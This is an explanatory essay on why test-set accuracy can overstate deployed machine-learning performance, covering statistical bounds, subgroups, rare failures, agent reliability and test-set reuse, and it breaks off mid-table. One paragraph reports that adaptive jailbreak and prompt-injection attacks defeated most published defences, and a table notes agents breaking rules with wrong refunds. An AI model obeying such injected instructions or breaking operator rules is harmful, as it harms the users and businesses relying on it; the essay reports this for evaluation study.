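# Train, then test: why good test-set accuracy does not guarantee robust performance in deployment

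## What does a test score measure?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, its most common form, a developer gathers inputs with known answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses or last year's students with their exam results, and a computer searches for a function that reproduces those answers. That function is the model. The developer hopes it will also be right about inputs nobody has answered yet, and the usual evidence for this is its score on examples kept out of the search. That score is a large part of the case for deployment, which means using the model on real inputs where its outputs have consequences.

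Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, has a small example that is enough to show the procedure. A university wants to predict, from a student's marks on five home assignments, whether the student will pass the final exam. The recipe goes like this:

1. Collect labelled examples: for each of last year's students, the five marks and the exam result.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
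3. Pick a family of candidate models and find the member with the lowest average error on the training set. One simple family gives each assignment a weight, adds up the weighted marks and predicts a pass above some threshold. Fitting it means searching for the weights and the threshold that put the fewest training students on the wrong side.
4. Fit some rival families or settings too, and keep whichever version has the lowest error on the validation set. A rival here might be "K nearest neighbours", which finds the K training students with the most similar marks and goes with the majority of their results. Somebody has to choose K.
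5. Score the surviving version, once, on the test set, and report that number.

To say what the number means takes a little notation. Let $P$ be the distribution of the data, that is, the probabilities with which different inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$ occur in a given setting. Let $\ell(y', y)$ be the loss, the cost of answering $y'$ when the right answer is $y$. The commonest choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

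$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

With zero-one loss this is just the probability that the model gets the next example wrong, and accuracy is one minus it. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has $P$. What a developer can compute is the average loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples, the empirical risk:

$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Step 3 chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk on the training set $S$, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The generalisation gap is the difference $R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)$. All of this assumes that training, test and deployment examples are independent draws from the same distribution $P$, which is known as the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption.

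### Why training error flatters the model

When a nearest-neighbour model with K = 1 is given a student from its training set, the closest match is that same student, so the model returns the recorded result. Its training error is therefore zero on any data in which no two students have identical marks and different results. Its risk can still be high. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that a one-nearest-neighbour model had an error rate of 47.5% on one of the oldest datasets in the field, a collection of hand-printed letters and digits from around 1960. Because the model's training error is zero, its generalisation gap is also nearly half.

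A model like this is a lookup table that tolerates small differences between a new input and a stored one. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page of course notes, explains that if a developer knew every possible input would appear in the training data, some form of lookup would be enough.

Less extreme models have a milder form of the same problem. Seldin compares fitting a model to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck, and that shot will overstate how well the archer will do in the competition. ERM similarly chooses the model with the lowest training error from an enormous set of candidates. The chosen model's training error therefore tends to be lower than its risk, and a richer family of candidates makes a lucky fit more likely.

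The solution is to measure error on examples that had no influence on the choice of model. Suppose we replace one test student with a new student from the same distribution. The fitted model doesn't change, whereas replacing a training student might have led the search to a different model. For the fitted model, test examples are therefore interchangeable with future examples from that distribution in a way that training examples are not. This means that the expected test error equals the risk, so the test error is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

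Unbiased is a weaker compliment than it sounds. A test set with a single example also gives an unbiased estimate, and that estimate is always either 0% or 100%. At the opposite extreme, as Seldin notes, a developer who trains on one example and tests on all the others gets an excellent estimate of a worthless model, since a classifier trained on one student who passed will typically predict a pass for everybody. Where to cut between these extremes is an old question. Highleyman (1962), the engineer who assembled those hand-printed characters, concluded that the share of the data used for testing should never be smaller than the share used for design, and should sometimes be a good deal larger. Few people follow his advice now. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the standard tests in the field, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual version. (Its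 creators originally made the two halves equal, according to Hardt and Recht, but researchers settled on the smaller test set.)

When a developer picks the model with the lowest validation error, that error tends to underestimate the model's true risk. Suppose twenty candidate models all have a true risk of exactly 10%, and the validation set has 1,000 examples. Each model's validation error will typically vary around 10% by about one percentage point, and if these variations are independent, the lowest of the twenty errors will be about 8.2% on average. The chosen model's risk is still 10%. Developers need fresh examples to see this, so they keep a third set for testing. Seldin stresses that calling a set "the test set" achieves nothing by itself. If a developer dislikes the test result, tries a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it does better on the same examples, the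 test set has become a second validation set.

### How far off can the score be?

With zero-one loss, each test example is like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $R_P(f)$. The question is how many flips it takes to learn the bias. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, answers it for any model fixed in advance and any loss that lies between 0 and 1. If the test set $T$ has $m$ examples, then

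$$\Pr\left(|\hat R_T(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{2m}}$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ this is $\sqrt{0.000184}$, or about 0.0136. If a model gets 8% of 10,000 test examples wrong, its risk lies between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%. A developer who always reasons this way will be wrong for at most one test set in twenty. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, so it is 13.6 percentage points for 100 examples, 4.3 for 1,000, and 0.14 for a million.

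The formula includes neither the size of the training set nor anything about the model. The margin of error is the same 1.4 points for a network with billions of parameters as for a threshold on five homework marks. We can therefore put valid error bars on a model's risk without understanding how it works or having a theory of students or handwriting. This also bears on Highleyman's rule, because the precision of the estimate depends on the absolute number of test examples, not their share of the total. Ten thousand test examples are plenty for many purposes, even when the training set is much larger.

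Hoeffding's margin is conservative because it has to cover every possible error rate. For a model with an error rate near 1%, the ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about plus or minus 0.2 points on 10,000 examples. Even that margin can be too wide for the comparisons people make with test scores. The MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, which Hardt and Recht reprint, lists one neural network at 0.8% error and another at 0.7%, or 80 mistakes against 70. The two intervals overlap heavily, and deciding whether the second network was really better would require knowing how many images the two networks classified differently.

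### What the guarantee rests on

Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem, so applying it gives a wrong answer only when its assumptions are false.

A test score is a reliable estimate only if the test examples are drawn independently. TIMIT, an early collection of recorded American speech, contains 6,300 utterances from only 630 people, ten sentences each. A random split of the utterances would put most speakers on both sides, so the score would partly measure how well the system handles voices already in its training data. If all ten recordings of a speaker also tend to succeed or fail together, a test set of 1,000 recordings from 100 speakers gives about as much information as 100 independent examples, and the margin of error is closer to 14 percentage points than 4. Sara Beery, who teaches machine learning at MIT, said in a 2024 lecture that when she reviews ecology papers, the evaluation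 often doesn't match the claims. She said that off-the-shelf tools split at random by default, which makes expectations of the model falsely high when the data are strongly correlated in space, time or context. She recommends matching the split to the claim. A system that identifies individual macaques in one national park can support a claim about monitoring that park in future if it has been tested across changes in those macaques over time. Seldin similarly advises training on earlier product reviews and validating on later ones.

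The model also has to be fixed without any help from the test set, for the reason already given.

The examples met in deployment must also come from the same $P$ as the test set. Even within a benchmark, it can take work to give two sets of examples the same distribution, as the history of MNIST shows. In the original data, collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), about two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high-school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again, so that training and test images came from one distribution, at least approximately. But that distribution was a product of the mixing, and a bank or a post office would not receive digits from those two groups in those proportions. Beery writes that the assumption that training and test distributions are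 equal "is never true in the real world". A difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution is called distribution shift.

Finally, the loss has to measure what people care about. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Two alarms that each make ten mistakes in 10,000 predictions are both 99.9% accurate, but ten false alarms cost 20,000 kroner and ten missed fires cost 30 million. At these prices, it is worth calling the brigade whenever the probability of fire exceeds about 0.07%, a policy that maximising accuracy would not produce. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the best threshold would be lower, even with the same alarm and the same fires.

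Replacing accuracy with the true costs also has a drawback, because Hoeffding's margin scales with the range of the loss. If the loss runs from 0 to 3,000,000 kroner, 10,000 test examples determine the average cost per prediction only to within about 41,000 kroner, some twenty times the price of a call-out. Sharper inequalities exist for particular cases, but when rare mistakes carry most of the cost, a test set large enough to measure accuracy may provide very little information about cost.

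### Where the held-out test came from

Testing on separate data was already common practice when Highleyman examined it in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962). He describes an experimenter who designs a recognition machine from one set of sample patterns, tests it on a different set, and uses the proportion of misread patterns to estimate the error probability. Highleyman then asks how good that estimate is. He also shared his data. Hardt and Recht trace copies to several American universities, Honeywell, Imperial College in London and the Stanford Research Institute, where John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart reduced the test error to 31.7%. In an informal trial, human readers misread 15.7% of the characters. These results could be compared because everyone used the same characters, and the Stanford group concluded that the field needed larger and better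 datasets.

*Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how shared public benchmarks became an institution only in the 1980s, largely for administrative reasons. Funders had grown tired of artificial-intelligence projects that promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, proposed to restore their confidence with stricter evaluation. NIST would curate common speech datasets, including TIMIT, and Wayne would grade his programme by performance on them. Kenneth Ward Church, a computational linguist quoted in the chapter, called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also recalled that researchers who had at first objected to a test twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put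 a collection of datasets online for public download, and comparison on common data spread to the rest of machine learning. MNIST followed in 1998. The ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, ran from 2010 to 2017, and a neural network's wide winning margin in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning.

There are decent reasons why this worked. A researcher who reports a result on a public dataset cannot easily have picked the inputs to suit the method. *Datasets* observes that translation researchers may even point out that none of them speaks the language in question. A common test set also removes one source of noise from comparisons, since two groups that each collected their own data could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the methods or the data. And a leaderboard can settle arguments that reasoning alone had left open. The Netflix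 Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006, is often credited with showing that a technique called matrix factorisation worked well for recommendations. Other researchers had proposed the technique for films eight years earlier, but its advantage became clear only when 5,169 teams competed on one dataset. Netflix was also careful to use half of the secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half only to choose the winner.

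*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method of evaluating models today. It counts the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded in part to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, for predicting protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians prescribed keeping the test set locked away and practitioners put it on the internet. He still thinks benchmarks drove real progress, and the record seems to support him, with exceptions. In the 1990s, a rival method called the support vector machine did about as well as neural networks on digit recognition. According to *Datasets*, this was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled, and their clear superiority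 on harder tasks became apparent only much later.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

A benchmark score normally measures accuracy, the share of right answers under one distribution. Robustness and reliability are different properties, but people who hear that a system scored 99% tend to conclude that it has them too.

Robustness is how far performance holds when inputs or conditions change. In the notation above, accuracy depends on $R_P(f)$ alone, while robustness depends on $R_Q(f)$ for other distributions $Q$ that the system might plausibly meet. Beery showed her students a photograph of a pig that a classifier labelled correctly with 91% confidence. When a faint pattern calculated to do as much damage as possible was added, the classifier gave a different label, though the picture looked identical to her. She described such models as mostly accurate and very brittle. A model can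 be both because the test set contains no images altered in this way, so errors on them do not lower its score.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds over repeated use, and how bad its failures are. Suppose a machine reads five-digit postcodes and gets each digit right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it reads about 95% of the codes correctly and misroutes about 4,900 of every 100,000 letters. Another machine with the same 99% accuracy might make nearly all its mistakes on sevens with a crossbar. The sorting office could learn to send those letters to a clerk, which it could not do if the mistakes were random. A third machine might reject letters with an illegible digit, and an unread letter is usually less of a problem than one sent to the wrong city. Highleyman's experimenter counted misread and rejected patterns separately for a machine of this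 kind, whereas a single accuracy figure combines them.

Anyone who deploys a model based on its test score assumes that average loss is the quantity that matters, that the test set was not used to develop the model, that deployment data will resemble test data, and that two models with equal scores will behave alike in use. If the output feeds into an action, they also assume that a system that reads its input correctly will take the right action. Any one of these assumptions can fail in deployment while the others hold.

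## What does an average score hide?

If the test set is large, nobody has used it to develop the model, and deployment inputs come from the same distribution $P$, then test accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy in use. But it is still an average over many inputs, and a person who depends on the model may care about one kind of input, a rare but disastrous error, or the same request made every day for a year.

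A system can do well on its test set and still not work for its application. The machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng, in *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, describes a conversation he has heard too many times, in which a product manager complains that a system doesn't work for the application and the engineer answers that it did well on the test set.

### Subgroups

Imagine a model that is right on 97.9% of ordinary cases, which make up 95% of the inputs, and on only 40% of an unusual kind that makes up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

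$$0.95 \times 0.979 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.930 + 0.020 = 0.950$$

A model that gets 95% of both kinds of cases right has the same average score as the lopsided model. But 60% of the lopsided model's errors fall on 5% of the cases, and if the question has a yes-or-no answer, random guessing would be more accurate for the people in those cases.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. If $G$ is the group that an input belongs to, it is

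$$\min_{g}\ \Pr(f(X) = Y \mid G = g)$$

which is 40% for the lopsided model and 95% for the even one. Developers can also train for it. A method called GroupDRO, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes as the standard worst-group objective, looks for the model whose highest average loss in any group is as low as possible.

Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more data than measuring average accuracy. Only about 500 of 10,000 test examples would belong to the unusual 5%, so Hoeffding's margin for that group is 6 percentage points instead of 1.4. For a group that makes up 0.5% of inputs, it is 19 points. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so a developer who checks hundreds of small groups will probably find one with alarmingly low measured accuracy, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them.

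All of this assumes that somebody recorded which group each example belongs to, but in medicine, often nobody has. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) points out that the labels in medical datasets describe the variation among patients only coarsely. One label can cover several kinds of case that differ in appearance and medical importance. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain such unrecognised subsets.

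Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' best-known case is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the positive images came from patients who already had a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. They scored a classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The drain is a shortcut, a visible cue that goes with the diagnosis but is not the disease. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. Across the team's experiments, performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%.

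The same researchers describe three ways to look for such subsets, each with gaps. Experts can write a fuller list of subtypes and relabel the test images, or look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. The usual check in medicine is to split results by recorded attributes such as age or sex, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this cannot find failures tied to properties of the image signal that clinical records don't include. The same paper describes a problem with clustering, which typically uses the network's internal representation of the images. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, so the representation may have lost the difference that explains the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues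 still found that simple clustering helps.

A good worst-group accuracy therefore means that the model doesn't do badly on any of the groups somebody listed. Those groups can also be kinds of input, such as the search queries in Ng's example. Users forgive a mediocre answer to "apple pie recipe", but somebody who types "youtube" wants one particular site and will lose trust in a search engine that fails to return it. In theory, giving queries like "youtube" more weight in the test score would solve the problem, but Ng says that this doesn't always work in practice.

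### Rare failures

A developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures at all. How high could the failure rate still be?

If each trial fails with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

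For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests with no failures, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound of over 1% because it doesn't use the fact that there were no failures.

If tests show only that a system's failure rate is at most 0.03%, a system that makes a million decisions a day could have anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests with no failures.

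Driving is the standard example, because people are better at it than the accident statistics might suggest. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American death rate in 2013 of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

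This is the optimistic case, since even a very good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. After that, the relative margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than people, a developer who wants an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence needs about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Injury rates are easier to measure because injuries are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without one would show that the injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

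Ten years later, there is a fleet large enough to compare with these numbers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't settle their question, because their figure applies only to a record with no deaths and Waymo's table counts deaths and serious injuries together. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Deaths alone are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes far more miles. Waymo (2026) put its pace in June at more than 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million a week, 11 billion miles would take a little over fifty years. A bigger safety advantage would show up sooner. If the cars' true death rate were half the human rate,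 Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 1.1 billion miles, or five to six years.

Waymo's city-by-city table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but this is strong evidence of safer driving in Los Angeles and very weak evidence in Atlanta. Waymo drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles, over which human drivers would have had about ten such crashes. The chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none is about 1 in 22,000. In Atlanta, it drove 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

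An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's cars may perform worse in Austin, but the institute cautioned that its sample there was small. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can work as publicity and play down edge cases, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. His criticism doesn't make the injury figures wrong, but an injury rate leaves out failures such as a car blocking a junction.

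### Worst cases

The arithmetic so far treats failures as accidents that turn up at random. Some failures happen because somebody looks for them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model go wrong, like the photograph of a pig that Beery showed her students. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker tries to find a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss as large as possible:

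$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The risk from the previous section averages the loss over inputs as they naturally occur. Here, the attacker chooses the input.

A simple model shows why random sampling almost never finds these errors. Suppose a classifier scores an image by the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of its $d$ pixel values, and an attacker may move each value up or down by $\varepsilon$. An attacker who picks every direction to lower the score reduces it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When the weights are all the same size, the attacker's change is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so that factor is 388. Random noise would therefore almost never produce the change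 that the attacker can make on the first try. Neural networks are not linear, but many of them are close enough to linear over tiny changes for the same attack to work.

Language models have the same weakness with text, where the altered input might be a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model break its rules) or a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material that the model reads). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against these attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations largely used attacks that existed before the defence did. A good average against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against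 an attacker who can read it and try again.

### Repeated runs

A classifier usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, but an AI agent often doesn't. An agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Small differences in one step can change the rest of a run, so each task $t$ has its own probability of success, $p_t$.

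Two measures describe what happens over $k$ attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that they all do:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_t\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t^{\,k}\big]$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep one that works. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund request for eight customers should look at pass^k, because it wants all eight to go right.

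An erratic agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.9 has the same 90% accuracy as a steady agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The erratic agent's pass^8 is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, and its pass@8 is almost exactly 1. The steady agent scores 0.9 on both because it fails the same tasks on every attempt. Any agent with 90% accuracy has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.9, and a benchmark that runs each task once can't narrow that range.

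The steady agent, like the postcode reader that misreads only crossed sevens, is usually easier to deploy, provided someone can identify the tasks it fails. The erratic agent might still be more useful if its work is easy to check, since it nearly always succeeds after enough attempts.

### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

The most thorough test of this so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026). They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. These questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings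 or issuing refunds.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of every instruction, made its tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the data it received, and asked it after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They computed twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Change over about two years of models |
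|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost the same | Little; outcomes still vary a good deal between runs |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Tool failures and formats near the ceiling for most models; rewording still a problem for many, with modest gains in the newest |
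| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Match with the success rate clearly better; separation of successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Breaches clearly rarer in recent models; wrong charges and refunds still the commonest kind |

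Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, newer models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall but not at identifying which of their answers are wrong, so their estimates are little help to someone deciding which answers to check.

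The overall score is a limited measure of improvement. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That choice is sensible, but it means the main finding of small improvements excludes one of the dimensions that improved most. Two of the three robustness metrics were also already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise.

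The outcome-consistency metric also needs careful reading. It averages $1 - 4q(1-q)$ over all tasks, where $q$ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. With many runs per task, an agent that solves every task 10% of the time scores 0.64, as does one that solves every task 90% of the time. Moving from 10% to 90% would raise pass^8 from one in a hundred million to 0.43, but the consistency score would be 0.64 both before and after. The metric was designed to measure consistency independently of capability, and it does, so a flat line on it is compatible with agents that have become far more dependable in the everyday sense. Five runs per task are also too few to measure consistency accurately. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average from five runs, although its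 true consistency is zero.

The benchmark itself can be unreliable. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on these clean tasks than on the full set, and of the reliability dimensions, predictability improved most. An agent that is rightly confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks explain only part of the problem. However, 26 tasks is a very small sample. If they represent a wider population of airline requests, Hoeffding's margin for an average over them is about 27 percentage points.

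Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have given a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations, and it makes mistakes. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs wherever they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

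### Will capability bring reliability by itself?

One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. This is true of an agent that never fails, since it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. At high enough accuracy, an agent that sometimes fails also has little room to be inconsistent. For an agent with accuracy $a$, pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) is at least $a^8$, which is 0.43 at 90% accuracy, 0.92 at 99% and 0.99 at 99.9%.

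Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about the limit but answer that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to persist because people design harder benchmarks as models improve. Their data support them on consistency and on picking out likely failures, both of which improved little as accuracy rose. The reply has more support on two other measures, since models broke rules noticeably less often and their confidence matched their success rates noticeably better. Developers may have trained for these two improvements on purpose, in which case greater capability alone didn't produce them. The researchers couldn't tell, because the companies' training methods are not public.

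METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The tasks are mostly in software, and a task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it. METR fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. In late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of more than ten. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about seven minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds, but a fitted curve shouldn't be trusted that far from its data.

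Newer models have longer horizons. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that pace, if the gap between the best models' 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, the tasks they now complete half the time would reach an 80% success rate in about 14 months. So greater capability does seem to raise the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, after a delay. But an 80% success rate across tasks of one length does not show whether an agent's remaining failures are erratic or steady.

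Reliability also becomes harder to verify as a system improves, because failures become rarer, as Kalra and Paddock observe of driverless cars. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails at most once in a hundred tasks, and about three million to show that it fails at most once in a million.

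## Does reuse of the test set explain lower scores on new data?

Hoeffding's inequality covers a model that its developers fixed before looking at the test set. Hardly any models on public benchmarks meet this condition. Researchers try an idea, keep it if the test score goes up, and publish, and the next group starts from what they published. After ten years, the test scores have influenced which models exist. If those models then do worse on new data, an obvious suspicion is that their developers have been fitting them to the test set, which researchers call adaptive overfitting.

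### How reuse inflates a score

The highest of many scores on one test set tends to overstate that model's accuracy, just as the lowest of twenty validation errors understated the true error. A public benchmark has far more candidates, but it usually has more test examples too. If 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and make independent errors on the same 10,000 images, the highest score will be about 91.0% on average. With a million models, it would be about 91.5%.

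So picking the best of many models costs a point or so with a test set of this size. Hoeffding's margin tells a similar story. To cover $k$ models at once, all fixed in advance, it becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2m}}$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ test examples, this is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

Reuse can do much more damage when later models depend on earlier scores. For example, if a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. An experimenter submits 1,000 sets of random answers and reverses every set that scores below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. The best single set scores about 51.6%. A majority vote across all 1,000 sets scores about 60%, because it combines the information about the answer key that the experimenter gained from each score, but it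 would still get about 50% on new questions.

### Two rebuilt test sets

Researchers don't submit random guesses, so how far they had overfitted was an empirical question. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to answer it for two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

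CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. The photographs come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their keywords and drew new pictures from the most common keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". To repeat the original selection process, one researcher picked images, as a student had done for CIFAR-10, and another checked them, as a researcher had done. This produced 2,000 new test images.

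For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and collected pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate the selection frequencies of the old set and choose ten new images per class to match them, 10,000 in all. They ran no classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 images until they had finished collecting them.

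Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
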